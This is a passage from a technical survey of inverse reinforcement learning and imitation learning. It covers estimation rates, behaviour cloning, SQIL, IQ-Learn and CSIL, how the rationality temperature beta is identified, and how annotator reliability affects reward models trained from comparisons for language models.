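For the 100 trips, let $\mu$ take the direct route at A and choose each of the four actions at B with equal probability. The observed frequencies give $q=-1.238$ for the direct route and $-1.732$ for the detour, so the detour's reward is $-0.494$. This agrees well with the estimates from the earlier methods, although here we did not assume that the four actions at B are equally good.

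Repeated regression can diverge when the model is too simple to represent every value separately. In Kang's example with two states and no rewards, the first state leads to the second and the second leads to itself. A linear model forces the second state's value to be twice the first's, and 99% of the data come from the first state. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of regression multiplies the estimated values by about 1.94, so they grow without limit although the true values are zero.

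Kang's own method, GLADIUS, trains a single Q-network both to maximize the likelihood of the expert's actions and to minimize the squared error in the soft Bellman equation. It computes the squared error only for an anchor action, whose reward the researcher already knows. A second network predicts the average soft value of the next state, so the method can subtract the error due to random transitions. The convergence proof relies on conditions that hold for linear models and sufficiently wide neural networks.

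Belomestny and colleagues need no known reward. They choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it:

$$\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]\big)^2\Big].$$

In the coast example, with a discount factor of 0.5, this makes a day on the coast worth 0.2 more than a day in town, when the true difference is 1, and adds 0.4 for choosing the coast, when the true value is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the least-squares reward predicts that the expert will choose the coast 64% of the time, when the true figure is 71%.

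### How fast the errors shrink

Recent papers prove how quickly these estimates improve with more data, but they measure different errors.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the feature-matching method for linear rewards in a known environment with a fixed number of steps. They assume that the features are bounded, the weights lie within a fixed distance of zero, and no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. With $n$ independent trajectories, the squared error in the weights and the excess error in predicting whole trajectories both shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Earlier results had given only $1/\sqrt n$ for the excess prediction error. The expert doesn't have to be soft-optimal. If it isn't, the weights converge to the best-fitting ones.

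In the two-route task, for example, we can fix the weight on finishing through B at zero so that only the other weight is unknown. Its estimate then has a standard error of about 0.22 after 100 trips and 0.022 after 10,000.

They also prove that, for deterministic transitions and a soft-optimal expert, no method can beat this rate by more than a logarithmic factor. With random transitions the rate is still $1/n$, but the randomness can make the constant much larger. In the commuter's problem, the formula for this constant implies that feature matching needs about 34 times as many mornings as maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unknown whether any method for random transitions is both this data-efficient and practical to compute.

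Belomestny and colleagues bound the error in their least-squares reward, averaged over the states and actions the expert visits. Their data are one long run of $N$ steps. They assume the influence of the starting point fades reasonably fast and every estimated action probability is above some positive minimum. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the policy, the squared error shrinks like $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

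If the observer knows only that the soft Q-values are smooth, the rate depends on the number of dimensions $d$:

$$\text{squared error}\;\sim\;N^{-2k/(2k+d)},$$

where $k$ is roughly the number of derivatives that the soft Q-values have. With $k=2$, halving the squared error takes four times as much data in four dimensions and 16 times as much in twelve. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can do substantially better. The upper bound assumes exact knowledge of the transition probabilities and of how often the expert visits each state. Belomestny and colleagues also give a version that estimates both from the log.

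*Efficient Inference* focuses on estimating quantities that depend on the reward, such as how much better one policy is than another, more than on the whole reward. It proves that the error in these estimates is of order $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trajectories, and provides valid confidence intervals. Both results hold even when flexible machine-learning models estimate the policy and the transitions, but the discount factor must be known.

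The method adds a correction that removes most of the error from the first stage. Suppose an expert takes its worst action 9% of the time, but our classifier estimates 8%. The estimated log-probability is $\log 0.08=-2.526$, and the true value is $-2.408$. If the action makes up 9% of the logged choices, the correction is $0.09/0.08-1=0.125$, and adding it to the estimate gives $-2.401$. The error falls from 0.118 to 0.007.

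The correction divides by the estimated probability of the action. If the expert takes an action twice in a billion choices, a single appearance of that action in the log would get a weight of 500 million, so the method needs every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum.

### An expert that never varies

Every method in this section assumes a soft expert, but an optimal expert in the two-route task always takes the direct route. The table shows what each method would return given a log of 100 direct trips and an assumed temperature of 1.

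| Method | Where it uses the soft expert | Result for 100 direct trips |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, nested fixed point | To predict behaviour from the weights | Direct ahead by 6.7 after 100 gradient steps and by 11.3 after 10,000 |
| The same, with the length of the weight vector limited to $L$ | As above | Direct ahead by $1.41L$ |
| Conditional choice probabilities | To value later choices by their entropy | No value for B, which the log never reaches |
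| Adversarial IRL | To equate the classifier's score with a log-probability | Zero for direct, falling without limit for the detour |
| Regression on the log-policy, adding one to every count | To treat log-probabilities as rewards | Detour worse by 6.0, or by 10.6 with 10,000 trips |
| Least squares | As above | Zero for direct, nothing for the detour |

The true difference is 0.5. Any preference a method returns is for the direct route, but its size comes from when the researcher stopped, what limit they set or how they smoothed the counts.

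Coarse features can hide the problem. Suppose it rains on 27% of mornings, and a commuter always takes the direct train when it rains and the connecting route otherwise. If journey time is the only feature and the first train is late as often as expected, this commuter has the same feature counts as a softly rational commuter with a temperature of four minutes. Maximum causal entropy IRL then converges to a plausible value of 0.25 per minute, but the fitted model predicts the connecting route on 73% of rainy mornings, when this commuter never takes it.

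## Imitating a soft expert

An imitator can copy a softly rational expert's worse choices along with its better ones, aim only to get as much reward as the expert does, or infer the reward function and try to do better.

At an inverse temperature of 1, the three-action expert takes the actions worth 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so a perfect copy earns $0.665(2)+0.245(1)=1.575$ on average. An imitator that infers the reward differences and always takes the best action earns 2.

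In longer tasks, an imitator that tries to remove the noise by always taking the expert's most frequent action can earn less than the expert. In the two-route task at a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal expert takes the worse route 71% of the time and earns 0.65 on average. An imitator that always takes the more frequent route earns 0.5. One that infers the reward and plans with ordinary value iteration takes the direct route and earns 1.

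### When to remove the noise

There is no reason to copy the expert's worse choices if they are mistakes, but it is less clear what to do if the expert had reasons that the log doesn't record.

Suppose the three-action expert has hidden shocks to its utility and always picks the action that is best at that moment. Its average utility, counting the shocks, is 2.41. An imitator that copies the expert's frequencies but can't see the shocks averages 1.575, because its variation is unrelated to the expert's reasons. Always taking the first action averages 2. So copying meaningful variation without knowing the reasons for it can be worse than removing it. It is better to record the reasons, so that an imitator that knows the weather, for example, can take the direct train only when it rains.

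Copying the full distribution makes sense when the goal is to predict or simulate people, since a traffic simulator for testing self-driving cars, for example, needs drivers who sometimes brake late. Copying it also makes sense when unpredictability is part of the skill, as in penalty kicks, and when the log combines behavior from people who want different things.

### Cloning a distribution

Behaviour cloning is the usual name for imitation by fitting a classifier to the expert's actions. For a stochastic expert, the usual choice of loss is the log loss:

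$$\min_\pi\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{log}}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

If the policy has a separate entry for every state and action, the solution gives each action a probability equal to its observed frequency in that state. A loss that only counted wrong guesses would instead favour always predicting the most frequent action.

A stochastic expert is harder to clone than a deterministic one. If we know that an expert always takes the same action in a given state, we can learn that action from a single observation. If the expert instead chooses randomly between two actions, we have to estimate their probabilities, and a single observation shows only that the chosen action has nonzero probability. When the two actions are equally likely, the standard error of the estimated probability after $n$ observations is $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 0.05 for 100 observations and 0.005 for 10,000.

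Suppose heads earns 1 and tails earns 0. After 100 flips, the clone's average reward typically differs from the expert's by about 0.05, but it is as likely to be higher as lower. The difference averages to zero over many possible logs. The reward lost by imitating a stochastic expert therefore depends on whether we average over logs or consider only the one we have.

### How many demonstrations cloning needs

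*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) bounds the clone's loss of reward, averaged over possible sets of demonstrations. Each set has $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps, in a task with $S$ states, and the policy may differ at every step. The expected loss is at most of order $SH^2/n$ if the expert is deterministic, and at most of order $SH^2 \log(n)/n$ if the expert is stochastic.

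Earlier analyses required the clone's action probabilities to be close to the expert's, and the gap between them shrinks only like $\sqrt{A/n}$ with $A$ actions. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this requirement by showing that the expected loss comes only from trajectories that reach a state missing from the log. The factor $H^2$ arises because the imitator can reach such a state at any of the $H$ steps and may then earn nothing for the rest of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better in general, even if it can query the expert while acting.

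Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask what happens on a single log, with high probability. They assume that the expert's policy is one of $M$ candidates and that the total reward lies between 0 and $R$. For a deterministic expert, the loss is at most of order $R\log M/n$. For a stochastic one, leaving out constants and factors of $\log n$, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log M}{n}}+\frac{R\log M}{n},\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[(V^\pi(s_t)-Q^\pi(s_t,a_t))^2\big].$$

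Here $V^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ are ordinary values under the expert's policy. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. A coin flip between two equally good actions adds nothing to $\sigma^2$, while the three-action choice adds 0.42.

Foster and colleagues prove that the slower $1/\sqrt n$ rate is unavoidable for stochastic experts in general. They regard the earlier result's faster rate as an artefact of averaging over logs in small tables, where observed frequencies are correct on average.

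Their lower bound holds without any assumption about how the expert's choices relate to its reward. Imitation may be easier if the imitator can assume that the choices follow a softmax of the reward. With a log of 100 choices among three actions, the clone's average reward centers on 1.575, with a standard error of about 0.065. The chance that another action appears in that log at least as often as the best one is less than one in 50,000, so an imitator that takes the most frequent action almost certainly earns 2.

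The length of the task also matters more for stochastic experts. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R=H$, and the number of demonstrations needed grows like $H$ for a deterministic expert. For a stochastic expert, $\sigma^2$ can be as large as $H^2$, so the number can grow like $H^2$. But it grows like $H$ if no single action changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

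The result for deterministic experts is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' factor of $H^2$, because they allow an unrelated policy at every step, which makes $\log M$ itself grow with $H$. Foster and colleagues found that cloning a simulated walking robot did not get worse as the task got longer. Cloning did get worse with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complicated policy.

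Matching the full action distribution takes more demonstrations than matching the reward. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that adding one to every action count gives a clone whose KL divergence from the expert, summed over the task, is at most of order $SAH/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows with the number of actions, and the paper shows it is nearly the best possible.

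The clone is also a useful starting point for improvement if the imitator can later observe real rewards. In that case, the paper applies reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the clone. If the expert is close to optimal, the bound on the number of further episodes needed is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations.

### Learning from interaction without rewards

In adversarial imitation, the imitator can practise in the environment without seeing rewards, and looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every candidate reward. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeatedly pick a reward that favours the expert over the imitator's attempts so far, fit a model of the transitions, and plan for that reward. "Second-order" means that their bounds depend on the variance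 of the total reward.

With $K$ candidate rewards, the number of demonstrations needed depends on $\log K$ instead of $\log M$. This helps when the reward is simple but the policy is complicated. However, the variance $\sigma_G^2$ now includes randomness in the transitions as well as the expert's own. The table gives the loss after $n$ demonstrations when the reward per step is at most 1. It omits constants and, in the last two rows, factors of $\log n$.

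| Method | Deterministic expert | Stochastic expert |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, new policy at every step, average over logs | $SH^2/n$ | $SH^2\log n/n$ |
| Cloning with $M$ candidate policies, single log | $H\log M/n$ | $\sigma\sqrt{\log M/n}+H\log M/n$ |
| Adversarial imitation with $K$ candidate rewards, single log | $\sigma_G\sqrt{\log K/n}+H\log K/n$ | The same |

A deterministic expert in a random environment is therefore easy to clone but still slow to imitate adversarially, because adversarial imitation compares totals that depend partly on chance. Feature matching had the same problem when too many of the commuter's trains ran late.

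Li and colleagues tested their method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 64 demonstrations per task. On a walking humanoid, it scored 5,816 against the expert's 5,885, while cloning scored 343. On a simpler one-legged hopper, cloning came much closer to the expert, scoring 2,857 against 3,609.

### What the soft Bellman equation adds to cloning

Cloning gives no guidance in states the expert never visited. For example, a car can be on the road or on the verge, but the expert in the log always stays on the road. If the car slips onto the verge, a clone that stores a separate entry for each state is equally likely to drive back or stay there.

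To use what we know about the transitions, we can write the clone as a softmax over soft Q-values. At a temperature of 1, the log loss for each logged action is then $V(s)-Q(s,a)$. Any choice of Q-values also implies a reward, through the soft Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, object that cloning does not generally produce valid soft Q-values. Strictly speaking, it always does, because any $Q$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward $r_Q$. The equation helps only if we also restrict the reward, for example by penalising large values:

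$$\sum_{\text{expert's steps}}\log\frac{1}{\pi_Q(a\mid s)}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{all steps}}r_Q(s,a)^2.$$

The second sum includes steps from the imitator's own attempts, so it covers states that are missing from the log. Suppose staying on the road gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent on the roadside verge drives back onto the road two thirds of the time, although the log contains no examples of this. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost always drives back.

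### SQIL

SQIL, short for soft Q imitation learning, is a simpler version of this idea. It labels every step in the demonstrations with a reward of 1 and every step of the imitator's own with a reward of 0, then runs soft Q-learning on equal numbers of each. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[(Q(s,a)-1-\gamma V(s'))^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s'))^2\big].$$

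Reddy and colleagues show that, without discounting, the penalised cloning loss has the same gradient apart from an extra term for the value of the starting state.

In a driving game, SQIL and cloning both roughly matched the expert's score of 704 when the car started in its usual position. When it started at a right angle to the track, the expert scored 480, SQIL 375 and cloning −45. SQIL learned to turn back onto the road, even though the demonstrations never included that maneuver.

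In a lunar landing game, SQIL succeeded 89% of the time when the lander started in an unfamiliar position, compared with 7% for cloning. Removing parts of SQIL shows where this improvement comes from. SQIL's success rate fell to 12% without the imitator's own attempts, and to 41% with $\gamma=0$, which removes all information about what happens next.

SQIL's reward labels do not estimate what the expert wants. Even when the imitator acts like the expert, its steps enter the data with a reward of 0, so the effective reward for imitating falls over time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that SQIL matches the expert's behaviour, even with unlimited demonstrations.

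### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, learn the Q-values without fixing the reward labels in advance. They start from an adversarial problem in which one player chooses the reward and the other the policy. The best policy for any given $Q$ is a softmax, so the only unknown left is $Q$:

$$\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[r_Q(s,a)-\frac{r_Q(s,a)^2}{4c}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

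The constant $c$ controls the penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, this objective is the same as cloning. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows this for deterministic, undiscounted tasks, where the soft values cancel along each demonstration and leave only the log-probabilities of the expert's actions.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this part of the objective therefore leaves potential shaping undetermined. The penalty selects one of the compatible rewards. When the penalty is very small, this is the reward with the smallest average square, as in Belomestny and colleagues' method.

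With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best of three earlier methods. On the hopper, its learned rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But Garg and colleagues caution that the learned rewards depend on the environment's transitions, so they may not transfer to a different environment.

### Coherent Soft Imitation Learning

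Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, set out to improve on the clone. Their method, CSIL, first clones the expert as a policy $q$ and then uses the clone to define a reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}.$$

The reference policy $p$ is uniform. In states the expert visited, the expert's usual actions earn a positive reward and its rare actions earn a negative one. In other states, the clone should match $p$, so that every action earns zero reward and the imitator has a reason to return to states the expert visited. Ordinary neural networks don't match $p$ far from their training data, so Watson and colleagues had to design networks that would.

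At the original temperature $\alpha$, the clone is already soft-optimal for this reward, so CSIL continues training at a lower temperature. For the three-action expert, halving the temperature squares the action probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The average reward then rises from 1.575 to 1.85.

The uniform reference can be a problem when some states offer more actions than others. In the two-route task, the CSIL reward for a soft-optimal expert at a temperature of 1 is −0.54 for the direct route, 0.35 for the detour, and zero for the actions after the detour. Lowering the temperature would make the imitator take the detour, which is the worse route, more often.

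Watson and colleagues tested CSIL on a small grid where a wind absent during training could push the agent off course. CSIL scored 0.044, compared with 0.052 for the expert and 0.002 for cloning and IQ-Learn. On robot manipulation tasks, they found that the mostly positive rewards initially encouraged the robot to keep going instead of finishing, so they had to make the rewards negative.

CSIL also keeps its reward close to the clone's, which prevents the common problem of further training erasing what the clone learned. When Watson and colleagues started IQ-Learn from a cloned policy, this happened quickly because IQ-Learn's initial rewards were random.

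### Exploring more efficiently

CSIL and several other imitation methods use soft actor-critic, an algorithm that extends soft Q-learning to continuous actions by training a separate policy network. These methods rely on the soft policy's randomness to explore. *IL-SOAR* (Viel, Viano and Cevher, 2025) argues that this is inefficient because the randomness does not direct the imitator towards actions it has little information about.

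IL-SOAR trains several Q-networks, four in the experiments, on different parts of the data. It then gives each action an optimistic value, up to one standard deviation better than the networks' average. The networks' estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions, so the imitator tries those more often. The method doesn't change the assumed model of the expert.

On four simulated robots with 16 demonstrations each, adding this to CSIL and two other methods roughly halved the number of episodes they needed. Viel and colleagues set the limit on optimism separately for each method and robot, with values from 0.1 to 100, so getting the same benefit elsewhere may take some tuning.

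### Deterministic experts and mixed demonstrations

The table shows what each method would do in the three-action task with unlimited demonstrations. The second column is for the softly rational expert, and the last is for an expert that always takes the best action. Cloning reproduces the softly rational expert's action frequencies exactly. For IQ-Learn, the penalty is half the squared reward.

| Method | Copying the soft expert | Average reward | Copying the deterministic expert |
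|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67% / 24% / 9% | 1.58 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| SQIL, temperature 1 | 40% / 33% / 27% | 1.13 | 49% / 25% / 25% |
| SQIL, temperature 0.1 | 58% / 28% / 14% | 1.44 | 98.7% / 0.6% / 0.6% |
| IQ-Learn, temperature 1 | 52% / 31% / 17% | 1.35 | 100% / 0% / 0% |
| CSIL, half the temperature | 87% / 12% / 2% | 1.85 | 100% / 0% / 0% |

SQIL's labels and temperature add their own noise, so at a temperature of 1 it copies a deterministic expert only half the time. IQ-Learn copies the same expert exactly, because its penalty covers only the actions the expert takes. However, the rewards it implies for other actions fall without limit, as they do in adversarial IRL.

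Demonstrations from several people cause a different problem. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right. If the clone's distribution over steering angles must be a single bell curve, the log loss centres it on driving straight into the obstacle. A more flexible distribution can represent both habits.

Even a flexible policy can fail to reproduce a habit that spans several steps. Suppose one person drives to the station and back every day while another walks both ways, and the log records neither the person nor where the car is. A cloned policy chooses independently for each trip, so on one day in four it walks to the station and then tries to drive home. The guarantees for cloning don't cover this case unless the policy can also depend on the morning's choice. SQIL, IQ-Learn and CSIL have the same limitation because they learn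 a single set of Q-values for the whole log. The simplest remedy is to include the demonstrator's identity or recent actions in the state.

Even with a single choice, combining data from several people can hide what each of them wants. If 60% of commuters always take the direct train and 40% always take the connecting route, the combined data looks like one person with a mild preference for the direct train. At a temperature of 1, that preference is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, which may not describe anyone in the group. Halving the temperature, as CSIL might, would raise the share of direct trips to 69%, and removing the noise completely would raise it to 100%.

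## The temperature parameter

Most of the methods described so far assume that the observer knows the expert's temperature, but its value depends partly on the units of reward. Suppose we multiply every reward by a positive constant $c$ and divide the inverse temperature $\beta$ by $c$, which multiplies the temperature $\alpha$ by $c$. Multiplying all the soft values by $c$ then solves the new soft Bellman equation, because

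$$c\,V(s)=(c\alpha)\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{c\,Q(s,a)}{c\alpha}\Big).$$

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant and dividing $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels inside the exponential. This also holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose ordinary Q-values scale in the same way. An expert's choices therefore identify only the product of $\beta$ and the reward.

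A $\beta$ of 5 means nothing without a unit of reward. A commuter with a temperature of four minutes has a $\beta$ of 0.25 per minute, or 15 per hour. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is empty unless the reward scale is fixed.

The same problem affects comparisons between people. Suppose two commuters choose between routes that differ by four minutes, and one takes the faster route 73% of the time and the other 88%. If we assume a $\beta$ of 1 for both, we infer that a minute is worth 0.25 to the first and 0.5 to the second. But the second commuter may care no more about time than the first and may just be more attentive. A planner who added up the two rewards to design a timetable would give the more attentive commuter twice the weight. Ratios within one person's reward are safer to compare, because $\beta$ cancels. For example, if the routes also differ in price,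 we can compare how much each commuter would pay to save a minute.

### How much reward the noise loses

A soft-optimal expert's true return, which leaves out the entropy bonus, never falls as $\beta$ rises. Pitis gives a short proof. Let $G(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted reward and $H(\pi)$ its discounted causal entropy. Let $\pi_1$ be soft-optimal at temperature $\alpha_1$ and $\pi_2$ at a higher temperature $\alpha_2$. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

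$$G(\pi_1)+\alpha_1H(\pi_1)\ge G(\pi_2)+\alpha_1H(\pi_2),\qquad G(\pi_2)+\alpha_2H(\pi_2)\ge G(\pi_1)+\alpha_2H(\pi_1).$$

Adding these gives $(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)\big(H(\pi_2)-H(\pi_1)\big)\ge0$, so the policy at the higher temperature has at least as much entropy. The first inequality then gives

$$G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)\ge\alpha_1\big(H(\pi_2)-H(\pi_1)\big)\ge0.$$

The proof doesn't apply to a Boltzmann-rational expert, which can do worse as $\beta$ rises. Suppose one action ends the task with a reward of 0.5, and another leads to a state with 1,001 actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 while the rest give 0. As $\beta$ rises from near zero to 2, this expert's chance of entering that state rises from 50% to 73%, but its chance of taking the good action there stays below 1%. Its average reward falls from 0.25 to 0.14. A soft-optimal expert earns even less in this task, but its average reward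 rises from 0.0015 to 0.009.

Comparing the soft-optimal policy $\pi_\alpha$ with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ in the same way limits the loss. With at most $n$ actions in each state, the discounted entropy is at most $\log n/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_\alpha)\le\frac{\alpha\log n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The table applies this to the earlier one-state task, where two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the best possible return is 10.

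| Temperature | Actual loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.69 | 6.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 3.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |

At low temperatures, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/\alpha}$, up to a polynomial factor in $1/\alpha$. Here $\Delta$, which is 1 in this task, is the smallest gap between the best action's $Q^*$ and a suboptimal action's.

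### Setting or estimating beta

The simplest approach is to fix $\beta$ by convention. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier work often left $\beta$ out, which sets it to 1, or used one value for every kind of feedback. If all the data share one $\beta$ and the reward can take any scale, a wrong value only rescales the learned reward. A wrong value does more harm when the reward's scale is constrained, for example by a limit on the size of the reward weights, or when we combine data with different levels of noise.

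We can estimate $\beta$ by giving people a task whose reward we know. If a person makes choices $c_1,\dots,c_m$ from a set of options with known rewards $r(c)$, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\arg\max_\beta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\beta\,r(c_i)-\log\sum_c e^{\beta r(c)}\Big].$$

At this value, a softmax chooser would earn the same average reward as the person did, unless the person did worse than chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that $\beta$ is not identifiable without such a calibration reward. However, people may be more or less careful when pursuing a goal given by a researcher than when pursuing their own.

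Researchers can also let $\beta$ vary. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) lets it depend on the state, and the survey describes work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which it depends on the question and on who answers it. Letting $\beta$ vary is more realistic, but a softmax expert's choices then reveal less about what the expert values. An expert who chooses the worse lunch more often than the worse train may care less about lunch, or may just pay less attention when choosing it.

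### A separate beta for each kind of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether calibration improves reward learning from three kinds of feedback. People could demonstrate a task, choose the better of two trajectories, or stop a robot partway along its path. The researchers modeled demonstrations with the soft-optimal policy and the other two kinds with a softmax over the available trajectories or stopping points.

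The simulations used a grid of 100 squares in four colours, with a reward for each colour. All the candidate rewards had the same overall size, which fixed the scale so that $\beta$ had a definite meaning. The researchers estimated $\beta$ from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used it to infer an unknown reward from five more. For noisy simulated people, the estimated $\beta$ worked much better than assuming a value of 1, and about as well as using the true value.

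Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. To see why, suppose one option is better than another by 1, but we don't know which. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks the better option 62% of the time, so after seeing one choice we should be 62% confident that it was right. An observer who assumes a $\beta$ of 5 will be 99.3% confident but wrong 38% of the time. One who assumes 0.1 will be only 52.5% confident, but can still learn from further choices.

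Ghosal and colleagues also claim that, with a perfect demonstrator, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\beta$ the observer assumes. Their proof ignores the softmax's denominator, and the claim is false in general. If the true rewards of two options differ by 0.1, the true reward gives the correct choice a probability of 52.5% at a $\beta$ of 1, but a candidate reward with a difference of 1 gives it 73%. In their results, underestimating $\beta$ made the inferred reward values less accurate but did little harm to the behaviour planned from them.

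A fitted $\beta$ can partly make up for systematic errors. In one test, the simulated people were short-sighted and gave too much weight to the largest single reward. Average regret was 0.37 with a $\beta$ of 1, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases, on a scale where 0 means planning with the true reward and 1 means acting at random. Standard errors were about 0.1. Fitting $\beta$ did not help when the simulated people were too optimistic about chance events.

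The value of $\beta$ also affects which type of feedback is most informative. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from precise people, but comparisons were more informative from noisy people, even when $\beta$ was the same for both types of feedback. A noisy demonstrator has many options and often picks one that reveals little about the reward, whereas a comparison can offer two options selected to be informative.

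In one study, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the game at six steps per second and making the player's marker keep sliding. For each reward, they fitted $\beta$ to the data from the other four. The fitted $\beta$ did better than a $\beta$ of 1 for demonstrations ($p=0.02$) and when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request ($p=0.0001$). It made no significant difference for comparisons ($p=0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the small p-values may overstate the evidence.

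### Comparisons used to train language models

Comparisons are also the usual source of rewards for language models. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, which trains a reward model $r$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

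This is the log loss for the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

The Bradley–Terry model is a softmax over two options with $\beta = 1$. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) derives it from unobserved Gumbel noise in each annotator's own utility, but the usual procedure fits a single reward to all annotators' choices.

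The next stage of training has its own temperature, the weight on the KL penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this weight as a setting that developers control, not as a property of the annotators. The two temperatures still interact. If the annotators' true $\beta$ is 0.5, the learned rewards will be half their true size, and the same penalty weight will keep the model closer to the reference model. Pitis points out that only the ratio of the reward's scale to the penalty weight matters, so developers gain nothing by tuning both.

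### When some comparisons are less reliable

Using one $\beta$ for all comparisons is harmless if they are equally reliable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that when they aren't, the fitted reward can rank responses incorrectly even with unlimited data. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but annotators find some differences harder to notice than others. The table uses one version of this example.

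| Comparison | True difference | Beta | Choose the better response | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 |
| B or C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| A or C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.4 |

A majority chooses correctly in every pair. But with a single $\beta$, the log odds for A against C should equal the sum of the other two, 2.4, and they are only 0.4. No reward therefore fits all three comparisons. If each pair is equally common in the data, the Bradley–Terry model's fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B gets a higher reward than A, the best response.

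Dividing each log odds by the correct $\beta$ would recover the true differences, but we can't learn the correct $\beta$ from the choices alone. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that annotators rarely notice. Low reliability also makes data less useful. When $\beta$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons we need to tell which response is better.

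Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. A single reward per model could not explain about 4.2% of the variation in log odds, measured by weighted squares, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise ($p=0.008$). The excess is small, and Xing cautions that combining votes from different people and prompts could also produce it. The test would miss a consistent bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, because a single reward per model can represent it.

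### Lowering beta for biased judgements

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge how reliable each comparison is. The judge estimates the probability $D$ that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The comparison then gets

$$\beta=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big),$$

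and the training loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\big)$. In the main experiment $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4, so $\beta$ is 0.95 when $D$ is 0.3 and 0.05 when $D$ is 0.5. This is nearly a switch that turns suspicious comparisons off.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With a $\beta$ of 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward is higher for the biased answer by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. If the three biased choices have a $\beta$ of 0.05 and the correct one has 0.95, the reward is higher for the correct answer by about 2.5.

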